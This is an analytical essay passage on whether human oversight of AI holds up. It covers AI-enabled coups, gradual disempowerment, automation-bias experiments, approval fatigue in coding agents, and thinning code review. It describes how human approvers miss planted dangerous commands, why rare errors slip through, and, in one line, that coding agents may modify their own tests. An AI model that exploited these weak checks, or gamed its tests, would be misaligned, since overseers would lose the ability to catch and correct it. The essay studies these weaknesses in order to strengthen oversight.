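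A soldier's power to refuse is more precise than the technician's. He can stop the refrigeration, but that affects every product at once, whereas she can refuse one illegal order and obey the next. To do so, she has to understand what the order is for, while the person counting lorries may not know what the count is for. Her refusal can still only block an action, so it can stop a government from firing on a crowd without giving her any influence over its budget.

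The need for soldiers' cooperation isn't a reliable check on coups. Davidson and colleagues note that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A coup might therefore succeed even if most of the army is unwilling to join it.

Davidson and colleagues worry about advanced AI that could entirely replace soldiers and officials and be loyal to one person. They imagine a military that rushes to buy robots during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without a clear rule for which to obey when they conflict. Some of the robots would then obey an illegal order. Strikes and civil disobedience would do little against a ruler with an AI workforce, and he could eventually replace even his own supporters.

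They don't conclude that people must keep all these jobs. They want developers to build AI systems that refuse to help with coups, and governments to buy military AI from several suppliers so that nobody controls enough of it to seize power. These measures might preserve the check on power even where AI replaces people. But they also warn that AI systems will by default have less information about the situation than a person would, and will be easier to fool. For example, a soldier can look out of the window and see that the supposed rebels are unarmed, while an AI system may have only the information its commander gives it.

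If this argument is right, it matters a great deal which tasks stay human. People might still repair refrigerators and care for the elderly, at excellent wages, after machines had taken over the army and the tax office. The scarcity of their work would then give them almost no power to restrain whoever commanded those machines.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues extend the idea to society as a whole. People influence economies, governments and cultures deliberately, by voting or boycotting companies, but also simply by being needed, even when nobody makes a threat. A government that needs skilled workers builds schools, and one that relies on taxes and conscripts has to keep its citizens fairly content.

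People easily overlook the influence they get from being needed, because they have always had it. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour has received around 60% of it for over a century. Companies mostly sell to people who earned their money by working. If AI does the work instead, Kulveit and colleagues expect that money will no longer go mainly to workers, and companies will have less reason to make what workers want.

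Competition could erode human control even if no one plans to take power. A firm that insists on close human oversight could lose business to one that doesn't, and states could face similar pressure from their rivals. Elections might continue as usual while politicians relied on AI for advice, drafting and enforcement. Companies that grow rich from AI could also spend the money on lobbying against rules that would slow them down.

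Kulveit and colleagues agree with the scarcity argument that being needed gives people influence. Their paper includes a simple model in which wages rise for a while as automation spreads, much as we would expect from weak links, but collapse before automation is complete. High pay could therefore be a poor sign that people's influence is secure.

Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with how widely institutions depend on people. If 1% of adults did all the remaining essential work and received 60% of all income, labour's share would be the same as it is now, and those workers might be able to bargain very effectively. But the government would have little economic reason to educate or listen to the other 99%.

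Kulveit and colleagues' main real-world comparison is the rentier state, which lives largely on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes. Citizens who pay little tax tend to be less involved in politics, and the government can use its wealth to keep the army and the elite loyal. They expect a state that lives on AI profits to behave similarly. Mitchell offers a different explanation for why oil states tend to be less democratic. He complains that most writers on the subject look only at the money and ignore how companies produce and move the oil, and who can interrupt the supply.

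The two explanations have different consequences for AI. If citizens' political power depends on where the state gets its revenue, taxing AI companies and sharing out the proceeds could leave citizens comfortable but politically weak. If the ability to interrupt production matters more, the first question is whether anyone outside those companies could still halt the data centres. Both explanations could be true, and the comparison with oil can't show which matters more, because countries that live on oil revenue often also have few workers in a position to halt production.

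### Rights that outlast the need for people

Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that institutions will check one another, with governments regulating companies and public opinion restraining governments. They answer that influence can work in either direction, as when tobacco companies used their wealth for decades to shape policy and culture. A remedy in one area can also create a weakness in another. For example, if the state supports everyone who has lost their wages, people will rely on it even though it no longer needs them.

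A stronger objection is that people often keep rights after losing the leverage that won them. European workers didn't lose the vote when oil displaced coal. Retired people do little paid work, but they vote in large numbers, and politicians are reluctant to cut their pensions. Norway remained a democracy after it discovered oil in the North Sea. Laws, habits and a belief that everyone counts may protect people who aren't economically useful, and an AI system that followed the law would help maintain that protection.

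None of these examples quite tests the claim, however. When oil weakened the miners, European governments still needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Pensioners live among working relatives who expect to grow old themselves, and most Norwegians of working age have jobs and pay tax. No society has yet kept its democracy for long while needing hardly any of its people. Kulveit and colleagues can't show that rights would fail in those conditions. Their account of the incentives is plausible, but they don't measure how strong the incentives are or estimate how quickly influence would decline.

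The objection suggests that people would do better to use their scarcity to win lasting powers than to rely on it indefinitely. The miners' leverage lasted only a few decades, but the vote they helped to win remains. People who hold the last essential tasks could likewise seek powers that don't depend on their position, such as a legal right to inspect what the agents do or to elect some of the people who set the agents' aims. They would have to act while the firm still needed them. If wages do rise before they collapse, these workers may then be earning more than ever and see little reason to risk a dispute.

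## Whether a human approver can catch machine errors

A legal right to inspect what AI agents do is useful only if the inspector notices when something is wrong. Psychologists began testing how well people notice machine errors long before AI agents existed, mostly with simulated aircraft, and doctors have since tested it with medical images. They describe two weaknesses. Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor a system less closely when it is usually right, and so to miss problems it hasn't flagged. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion over other evidence, even when the suggestion is wrong.

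### Watching a machine that is usually right

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some, the system caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For the rest, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people with the variable one.

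When monitoring was their only task, the participants caught failures very efficiently, regardless of how the system behaved. This is fairly encouraging for an approver who does nothing else, but less so for someone who checks an agent's work between meetings. The sessions also lasted only half an hour, about as long as Bainbridge thought anyone could stay attentive to a display on which little happens.

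*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had a computer's advice with people who had none. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, appears to describe the same experiment in detail. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights, with a total of 100 events that required a response, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had a computer that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave the wrong instruction for six others. The students knew that the computer could be wrong and that their gauges and map were always accurate.

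Students who had the computer missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not flag, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the computer also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

These students already expected the computer to make mistakes. They guessed that it was right about 82% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time. Warning an approver that a system makes mistakes is therefore probably not enough to make her check it.

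Students with the computer responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it, so a firm that looked only at the total would reasonably buy the computer. But an overseer matters most when the computer fails. Among the events the computer failed to flag, students who relied on it missed more than 13 times as many as students who had never had it.

Professionals miss machine errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits through similar situations and found that making some of them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more often and make fewer errors, whatever the experimenters had told them, but they may simply have been more careful to begin with. Some pilots also falsely remembered seeing the readings they expected, so an approver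 could honestly say she had checked something when she hadn't.

### Doctors shown wrong answers

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

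| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the 12 mammograms with wrong AI suggestions wrong. However, Diagnostic Imaging noted that the radiologists never read the images without suggestions. If those 12 mammograms happened to be difficult, that would explain some of the gap in accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, adds that the AI system was simulated and had a high error rate, so the percentages may not carry over to a hospital. The high error rate could make them too optimistic as well as too pessimistic, since the radiologists had a dozen chances to become suspicious and a real system might give them far fewer.

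AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study by other radiologists. When an AI system failed to mark a cancer, the median reader's sensitivity (the share of cancers detected) fell from 71% to 39%. Readers also looked at these images less, and for less time.

False alarms may be easier for experts to resist. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a study in which nine readers looked for weak, bulging blood vessels in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable when they worked alone but only 23% after seeing the alarm. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. These percentages are rough, since each comes from only 30 ratings. Unlike a problem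 the machine has missed, though, a false alarm shows the expert where to look.

Language models might make automation bias worse, because they can express a weak conclusion in confident prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no direct test of it. Some evidence suggests that automation bias at least persists with language models. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases to diagnose with advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI. Half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases and scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for those who received sound advice. Only half of their cases contained planted errors, so the drop on those cases was presumably about twice as large.

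### Whether overseers lose their skill

The best evidence on whether people lose skills once they rely on AI, as Bainbridge would have expected, comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in a study reviewed by Zhou (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, followed 19 doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI for some colonoscopies in late 2021. The doctors had an average of 28 years' experience. In colonoscopies performed without AI, they found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time in the three months before AI was introduced and 22.4% of the time in the three months after.

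Two other groups found no such decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one Japanese centre for three years after it installed AI in half its examination rooms. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after researchers took it away.

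| Study | Doctors | Examinations | Detection without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 | 1,443 | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Okumura and colleagues | 53 | 4,712 | Did not decline |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 13 | 5,013 | 31.9% before and 36.3% after for inexperienced doctors; 28.3% and 27.2% for experienced ones |

The Norwegian changes were not statistically significant. The detection rates also can't be compared directly with the Polish ones, because Pedersen and colleagues counted polyps of at least 5 mm instead of adenomas. Individual doctors' results varied a lot around the averages. Six of the 13 Norwegian doctors did worse after using AI, five did better and two stayed about the same.

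None of these studies is conclusive. Zhou points out that the Polish patients in the before and after groups differed, and that nobody reported how long the doctors spent looking. The Polish doctors also found about as many advanced adenomas as before. The Japanese team included developers of the AI system, according to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study. Some of the inexperienced Norwegian doctors did only a few examinations in the last phase.

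Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing may explain the disagreement with the Polish study. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when their unassisted detection fell, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, the decline may be temporary. That would reassure a hospital worried about losing its AI system, but it would be less reassuring for the chilled-food firm's approver, who needs her own judgment while she is using the machine. She may also never do the underlying work herself, whereas all of these doctors kept examining patients.

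### Why rare errors get through

The approver also has to find errors that are much rarer than those in most of the experiments. Suppose the firm's agents submit 10,000 actions for approval each week, and 10 of them are harmful. The approver catches half of the harmful actions and wrongly stops 2% of the sound ones. Each week she misses five harmful actions and stops about 200 sound ones, so only 2.4% of the actions she stops are harmful.

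| | Harmful actions stopped | Sound actions stopped | Share of stops that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 5 of 10 | 200 | 2.4% |
| She catches 90% of harmful actions | 9 of 10 | 200 | 4.3% |
| She wrongly stops only 0.1% of sound actions | 5 of 10 | 10 | 33% |
| Ten times as many actions are harmful | 50 of 100 | 198 | 20% |

An approver who gets much better at spotting harm barely changes the last column, because sound actions outnumber harmful ones by 999 to one. To change it substantially, the approver would have to approve almost every sound action.

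For every correct stop, the approver makes 40 wrong ones that hold up her colleagues for nothing. If the firm scores her on the percentage of decisions she gets right, she gets about 98%, but she would get 99.9% by approving everything without looking. She would learn to approve, both from her experience at work and from her performance review.

The approver's checking could still be worth the money. If each wrong stop costs the firm £20 and her wages are £1,000 a week, the firm spends £5,000 to prevent five harms, which pays off if the average harm would cost more than £1,000. But the firm would have to know roughly how much harm she prevents, and her record of stops makes her look like a nuisance.

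The assumption that she catches half is also optimistic. If she reviews 10,000 actions in a 40-hour week, she has about 14 seconds for each. People are also worse at finding things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects on a screen. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. The errors the approver is looking for are ten times rarer, at one in a thousand actions.

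*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) hypothesizes that repeated satisfactory use can make people rely on a system more than it deserves, and that severe failures may be too rare to correct them. The paper doesn't test this hypothesis. If it is right, disasters may not happen often enough to break a human approver's habit of approving.

### When people and machines divide the work

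Recent studies cast doubt on the common assumption that a human and a machine will catch each other's errors, according to *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by several radiology societies. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examines the question more broadly by combining the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The shortfall was about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

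Within that average, combinations of people and AI tended to outperform either alone when the people were better at the task, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Combinations also did worse at making decisions than at creating things such as text, and approval is a decision. These experiments measured overall performance, though, and a firm might accept slightly worse decisions on average from a reviewer who prevented the occasional catastrophe.

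The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. The MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each examination, or to screening with AI. The AI scored each examination for risk, then two radiologists read those with the highest score and one radiologist read the rest. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. The rate of false alarms was about the same, and the radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

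*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* lists three ways to use AI in screening: replacing one of two readers, sorting examinations by risk, or advising a reader as she decides. The MASAI trial combined the last two. The AI largely determined how much human attention each examination got, but a radiologist still looked at every one.

The danger in this arrangement is that a scan that shows cancer may get a low score and so have only one human reader. Follow-up results in 2026 were reassuring. Women screened with AI had 1.55 cancers per 1,000 found between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the other group. But the trial compared two whole systems, so its results don't show how often a radiologist overruled a mistaken score.

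The chilled-food firm could sort its 10,000 actions in a similar way. Suppose a separate system sends the approver the 500 it rates riskiest, including eight of the ten harmful ones, and lets the rest through. She then has nearly five minutes for each. If she still catches half of the harmful actions she sees, she stops four, one fewer than before. If the extra time lets her catch three quarters, she stops six. Sorting helps only if it improves her judgment enough to make up for the two harmful actions the system let through, which she, unlike the radiologists, never sees.

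### Judging first and planting errors

A firm can also change when the approver sees the machine's answer. In an experiment with 199 participants, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's advice. Some participants had to decide for themselves before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. Together, these designs reduced overreliance more than showing people an explanation of the advice did, but they didn't eliminate it, and people liked them less.

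Recording a person's first judgment also shows how the machine changed it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms, then revised their ratings after seeing an AI's output. Sometimes they changed a rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, which is how such a system should help. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. If an approver had to write down her view before seeing the machine's, the firm could at least count how often she abandoned it. But she couldn't do this for 10,000 actions a week, so the firm would have to give her fewer.

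In another experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick taught people about automation bias. The training led them to follow fewer wrong instructions, but they were no better at noticing events the computer failed to flag. Two-person crews made as many errors of both kinds as people working alone. A second approver might be more useful if she judged each case without knowing what the first had decided.

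Several design ideas remain untested. Dratsch, for example, suggested to RSNA, the North American radiology society, that an AI system could display the probability that each output is correct. This would help only if the probabilities were accurate, but the agents in the Princeton tests were often as confident when wrong as when right.

Canaries, known errors planted among real cases, are more promising because they might improve an approver's attention as well as measure it. Airport security services use them, inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. If the chilled-food firm planted 50 harmful actions a week and the approver caught half of them, about 13% of her stops would be right instead of 2.4%. She would also find out quickly when she had missed a planted action. After four weeks, the firm would know her catch rate to within about seven percentage points. It could never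 learn this from the ten real harmful actions a week, because nobody else is looking for them.

In Parasuraman and colleagues' flight simulator study, people became complacent when the system's reliability was constant, even if it was poor, and stayed more alert when its reliability kept changing. The firm might therefore do better to plant many errors one day and none the next than to plant the same number every day. This is only an inference from a simulator, so the firm would need to test it. It would also need to make sure no agent carries out a planted action that the approver lets through.

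### Work the reviewer could not do alone

In the more successful cases, people had information that the machine didn't control, and they understood it well enough to see when the machine was wrong. The very experienced aneurysm readers could look at the scan and dismiss a false alarm. But the students ignored gauges they knew to be accurate, so good information isn't enough. People also need time to check it and a reason to expect that they will sometimes find an error.

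Nearly all of these people could have done the work without the machine. Students with no computer caught almost all of the events that the others missed, and the radiologists read mammograms for a living. But an AI agent may do work that its approver couldn't do, such as planning purchases and deliveries for 400 shops at once. Mitchell and colleagues point out that such open-ended output often has no single correct answer to check it against.

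The closest evidence is that the least experienced readers usually went along with the machine when it was wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly found that adding a person tended to make results worse when the AI was better at the task. An approver who is much worse at planning than the agents has no good way to decide when to overrule them. If she follows her instincts, she will often block a better plan than she could have made.

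However, some work is much easier to check than to do. The approver couldn't design the delivery schedule, but she could see that it left out a shop or had a driver driving for longer than the law allows. In most of these experiments, checking a case took about the same skill as judging it from scratch, so the results may underestimate how well people can check this kind of work. The results are a better guide to questions with no simple test, such as whether to rely on one supplier for all the firm's milk.

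A firm could test whether an approver can catch errors in a particular job by inserting a serious flaw into a sound plan and seeing whether she finds it, even if she couldn't have written the plan. Someone would have to devise convincing flaws, though, which takes much of the expertise she lacks. An AI system could devise them instead, but a high score would then show only that she can catch the kinds of mistake that system generated.

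## What happens when people approve machine decisions at scale

Researchers running an experiment know which of the machine's answers are wrong, but a firm that uses AI agents usually doesn't. The firm can easily count how often people approve the agents' requests, but not how often they should have refused. Most figures from real use therefore describe what approvers did rather than what they missed, and some come from the companies that sell the agents.

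### Permission to run a command

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, was built to ask its user's permission before running a command or changing a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and called the inattention that constant requests cause "approval fatigue". Anthropic may have calculated the two figures differently, so they don't establish a trend.

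Many users avoid permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules allow any program written in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything, so a user who writes one approves thousands of future actions without seeing them.

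Yet when Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time, so they are evidently willing to refuse some things. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and it probably arrives while the user is still thinking about the task. Rejecting it may also just be a request for changes.

Most permission requests are for safe, routine commands that a careful person would approve too, so the 97% approval rate alone doesn't support Anthropic's view that many users click without looking. Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not what it measured. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early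 in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which an AI classifier judges each action. The classifier blocked 937 of them and missed 116, of which the testers caught only six. Using both would have stopped 943 dangerous commands instead of 937, so the human approvers would have added very little.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the experiment to explain why it was changing the default, so independent researchers should repeat it. The testers had no project of their own to protect. Real users have more to lose, but they may be thinking about their work instead of the request. The decline over a session could partly be because people who click quickly get through more requests, so they make up a larger share of the later responses.

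Evidence from actual use supports the same conclusion, but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

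Anthropic responded to nominal human approval largely by removing the human approver. In August 2026 it began making Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier screens actions, the default for new sessions on several plans. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

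Other companies have told the US government about the same problem. Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both described approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in their responses to a 2026 consultation by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Microsoft argued that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a human reviewer. These companies would all benefit from agents that interrupt people less, but their statements are more credible because they admit that a safeguard the industry relies on doesn't work very well.

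Fewer approvals don't necessarily mean less supervision. In an earlier analysis, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and highly experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped checking each step and started watching for signs of trouble, much as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. It is unclear whether this catches as many errors, since users interrupt only when they notice something.

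### How experienced developers supervise agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, asked 17 developers how they oversee coding agents. They found four kinds of oversight:

- Before giving the agent a task, developers configure what it may do.
- They work out a plan with it.
- They watch it while it runs.
- They review what it has produced.

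The first two happen before the agent has done anything wrong, so a count of approvals and rejections misses much of the work.

The developers wanted efficient oversight and accepted that it wouldn't be perfect. Some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, which is risky because, as *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) notes, agents may modify their own tests. Mitchell and colleagues also describe an experienced developer from the interviews who relied too heavily on an agent when writing in an unfamiliar programming language. General experience was apparently not enough without knowledge of that language.

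Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, like the researchers, because confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk. The interviews can't show how common any of these habits are. But Dhanorkar and colleagues chose frequent users at well-resourced companies, and they expect less experienced people to find oversight harder.

Interviews in other fields suggest a similar drift. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 14 experts in areas including AI security and open-source intelligence. It reports that as agents prove useful, their operators review them less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and gradually hand over authority they never meant to give. This is expert opinion, and nobody has measured how fast it happens.

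### A company that doubled its output

Without permission requests, agents can work for longer, and people see the result at the end. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its business plans produce about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. A colleague normally reviews a pull request before someone merges it into the main version. Removing the small approvals makes this review more important and gives reviewers more to read.

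He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a software company through such an increase. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company supplied the researchers with records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, but took no part in the analysis.

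The average active developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. This doesn't seem to have been a trick to meet the target. Splitting the same work into more pull requests would have made them smaller, but the typical one grew from 35 lines to 61. Developers also worked only about one extra day a month.

Because more people were also contributing, the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. As in the Bun port, other AI systems took over much of the checking.

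The share of pull requests that received a substantive human review also fell, from 39% to 21%. He and colleagues call a review substantive if the reviewer wrote a comment, and a silent approval if not. Combining these shares with the growth in volume shows roughly how reviews changed for every 100 pull requests the company used to handle.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
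| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

By this estimate, reviewers commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. A manager who only counted reviews would see people doing more oversight, even though more of the code was going unread.

Reviewers did not treat AI-written code more casually than other code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. The decline came from the volume of pull requests and the company's decision to let some changes bypass human review. Pull requests that got a substantive review moved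 more slowly than before the surge.

The company is probably not typical. It was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on what engineers could spend on it, so He and colleagues regard its gain as an upper bound.

### What flat merge and revert rates show

Although review was thinner, the usual measures of quality changed little. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) fell slightly. A reader could easily conclude from these figures that human review had never achieved much.

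The merge rate can't support that conclusion, because it measures the decisions of the reviewers whose quality is in doubt. The rate would rise if they began to approve everything.

A revert is better evidence, since it usually means that something went wrong after merging, but somebody has to notice the fault first. Suppose 50 in every 1,000 pull requests are faulty. Careful reviewers stop 30, and colleagues later find and revert half of the remaining 20. If review gets worse and reviewers stop only 10, then 40 faulty changes get through. If fewer people also read the code after merging, colleagues might find only a quarter of those. Both cases produce 10 reverts per 1,000 pull requests, but in the second case twice as many faults get through and three times as many remain undiscovered.

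He and colleagues looked for other signs of trouble. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix within a week of merging AI-written code than within a week of merging other code. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, and the difference between the two increases was well within what chance could produce. The developers therefore seem mainly to have been busier. The test would miss faults that took months to appear or that somebody else fixed.

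The flat rates are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because reverts would probably have jumped if unread AI code had been full of obvious faults. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, the agents may have written good code, or the human comments may have been mostly about issues that don't lead to reverts. The results are also consistent with a slow build-up of hidden defects, which He and colleagues say they can't rule out.

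None of these rates measures whether the developers still understand their program, and a company's developers could lose that understanding without a single revert. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* describes an experiment in which coding agents helped developers complete an initial task but left them with a poorer understanding of the code. When the developers later had to extend the code without the agent, most of their advantage disappeared.

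### Mixed evidence from public projects

The evidence from public software projects is less consistent. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations involved in AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed this gap, which suggests that a few prolific people account for much of it.

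People who ran fleets of agents had the least review. The review rate for their pull requests fell below 30%, or to about 40% in projects that stayed active throughout. The rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so part of the difference predates them. Human comments per thousand lines of code also declined.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without explicit review. Contributors who owned little of the existing code got theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. One would expect the opposite, since outsiders know less about what their changes might break.

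Other studies suggest that reviewers still pay attention. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents received more comments on average than human ones, although people merged them faster. Comment counts can overstate human attention, though, because bots wrote about half the comments at the company He and colleagues studied. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that among pull requests reviewed by GitHub's Copilot, those written by bots had a merge rate 21.5% lower than the comparison group's, so projects weren't accepting everything they received.

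### Denials and targets approved in seconds

Bad code mostly harms the company that merges it or its customers. When people approve machine decisions about other people, a careless approval can harm someone who has no contact with the approver.

In March 2023, ProPublica and the Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system used by the American health insurer Cigna. The system compared the procedure on each claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. When they didn't match, it passed the claim to a company doctor to deny. According to internal documents, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

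Cigna disputed the report, saying that PxDx was simple sorting software without AI, that it was meant to speed up payment for common and relatively cheap procedures, and that the review took place after treatment, so nobody was refused care. That last point is fair, but a patient whose claim fails may still have to pay the bill. Policyholders sued in California in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to continue, but that ruling didn't settle whether the reviews were adequate.

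If the average is accurate, the doctors can't have read the patients' files. Cigna in effect argues that they didn't need to because matching codes requires no medical judgment, but if that is true, the doctors' approval added only their names to the software's decisions.

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people as suspected militants during the war in Gaza. Their sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mostly to confirm that the person was male. The officers also said the army knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

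The army denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to verify independently that each target met the legal criteria. The report relies on testimony, and the army's answer describes its rules, so neither measures how long officers typically spent reviewing each target or how many they rejected.

If the officer's account is accurate, his check could find only one kind of error. It would stop a strike on a woman whom the system had confused with a militant, but not one on a man with no connection to any armed group. If he had rejected 5% of targets, that rate would have looked like evidence of careful review, even though he never examined the most important question, which was whether the men he approved as targets belonged to an armed group.

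### Where people still change the result

At the other extreme, some people who work with agents contribute a great deal. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI said in September 2026 that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. These were internal research tasks, and the people involved presumably knew the work well and wanted it to succeed.

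OpenAI's figure suggests that human involvement was more than a formality, but it doesn't measure how much people did. An intervention might be a one-line answer to a question or an afternoon spent correcting the agent's approach. The figure also covers only successful tasks, so it can't show how often someone intervened and the task still failed, or how often an agent would have recovered by itself.

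Helping an agent finish a task is also different from stopping it from doing something it shouldn't. A researcher soon notices when an agent gets stuck, because she needs the result. She has much less reason to check whether it used a password without permission, especially if the experiment worked. Frequent intervention is good evidence that people are steering the work, but weaker evidence that they would catch this kind of misconduct.

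People can choose which machine decisions to check. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer named Kai who uses auto mode for all his coding and often runs three or four sessions at once. He switches it off when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request on his behalf, and he reads each review before it goes out. He still checks output that affects other people, though he has stopped checking what mostly affects his own work.

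### How to read an approval rate

The approval rate combines three things: how often the machine proposes something harmful, how often the reviewer stops it, and how often she stops something sound. If h is the share of proposals that are harmful, c the share of those she catches, and f the share of sound proposals she wrongly rejects, then:

Approval rate = 1 − hc − (1 − h)f

Many combinations give the same answer. In each of these invented cases, an approver sees 10,000 actions and approves 97% of them.

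| | Harmful actions proposed | Harmful actions stopped | Sound actions stopped | Harmful actions approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
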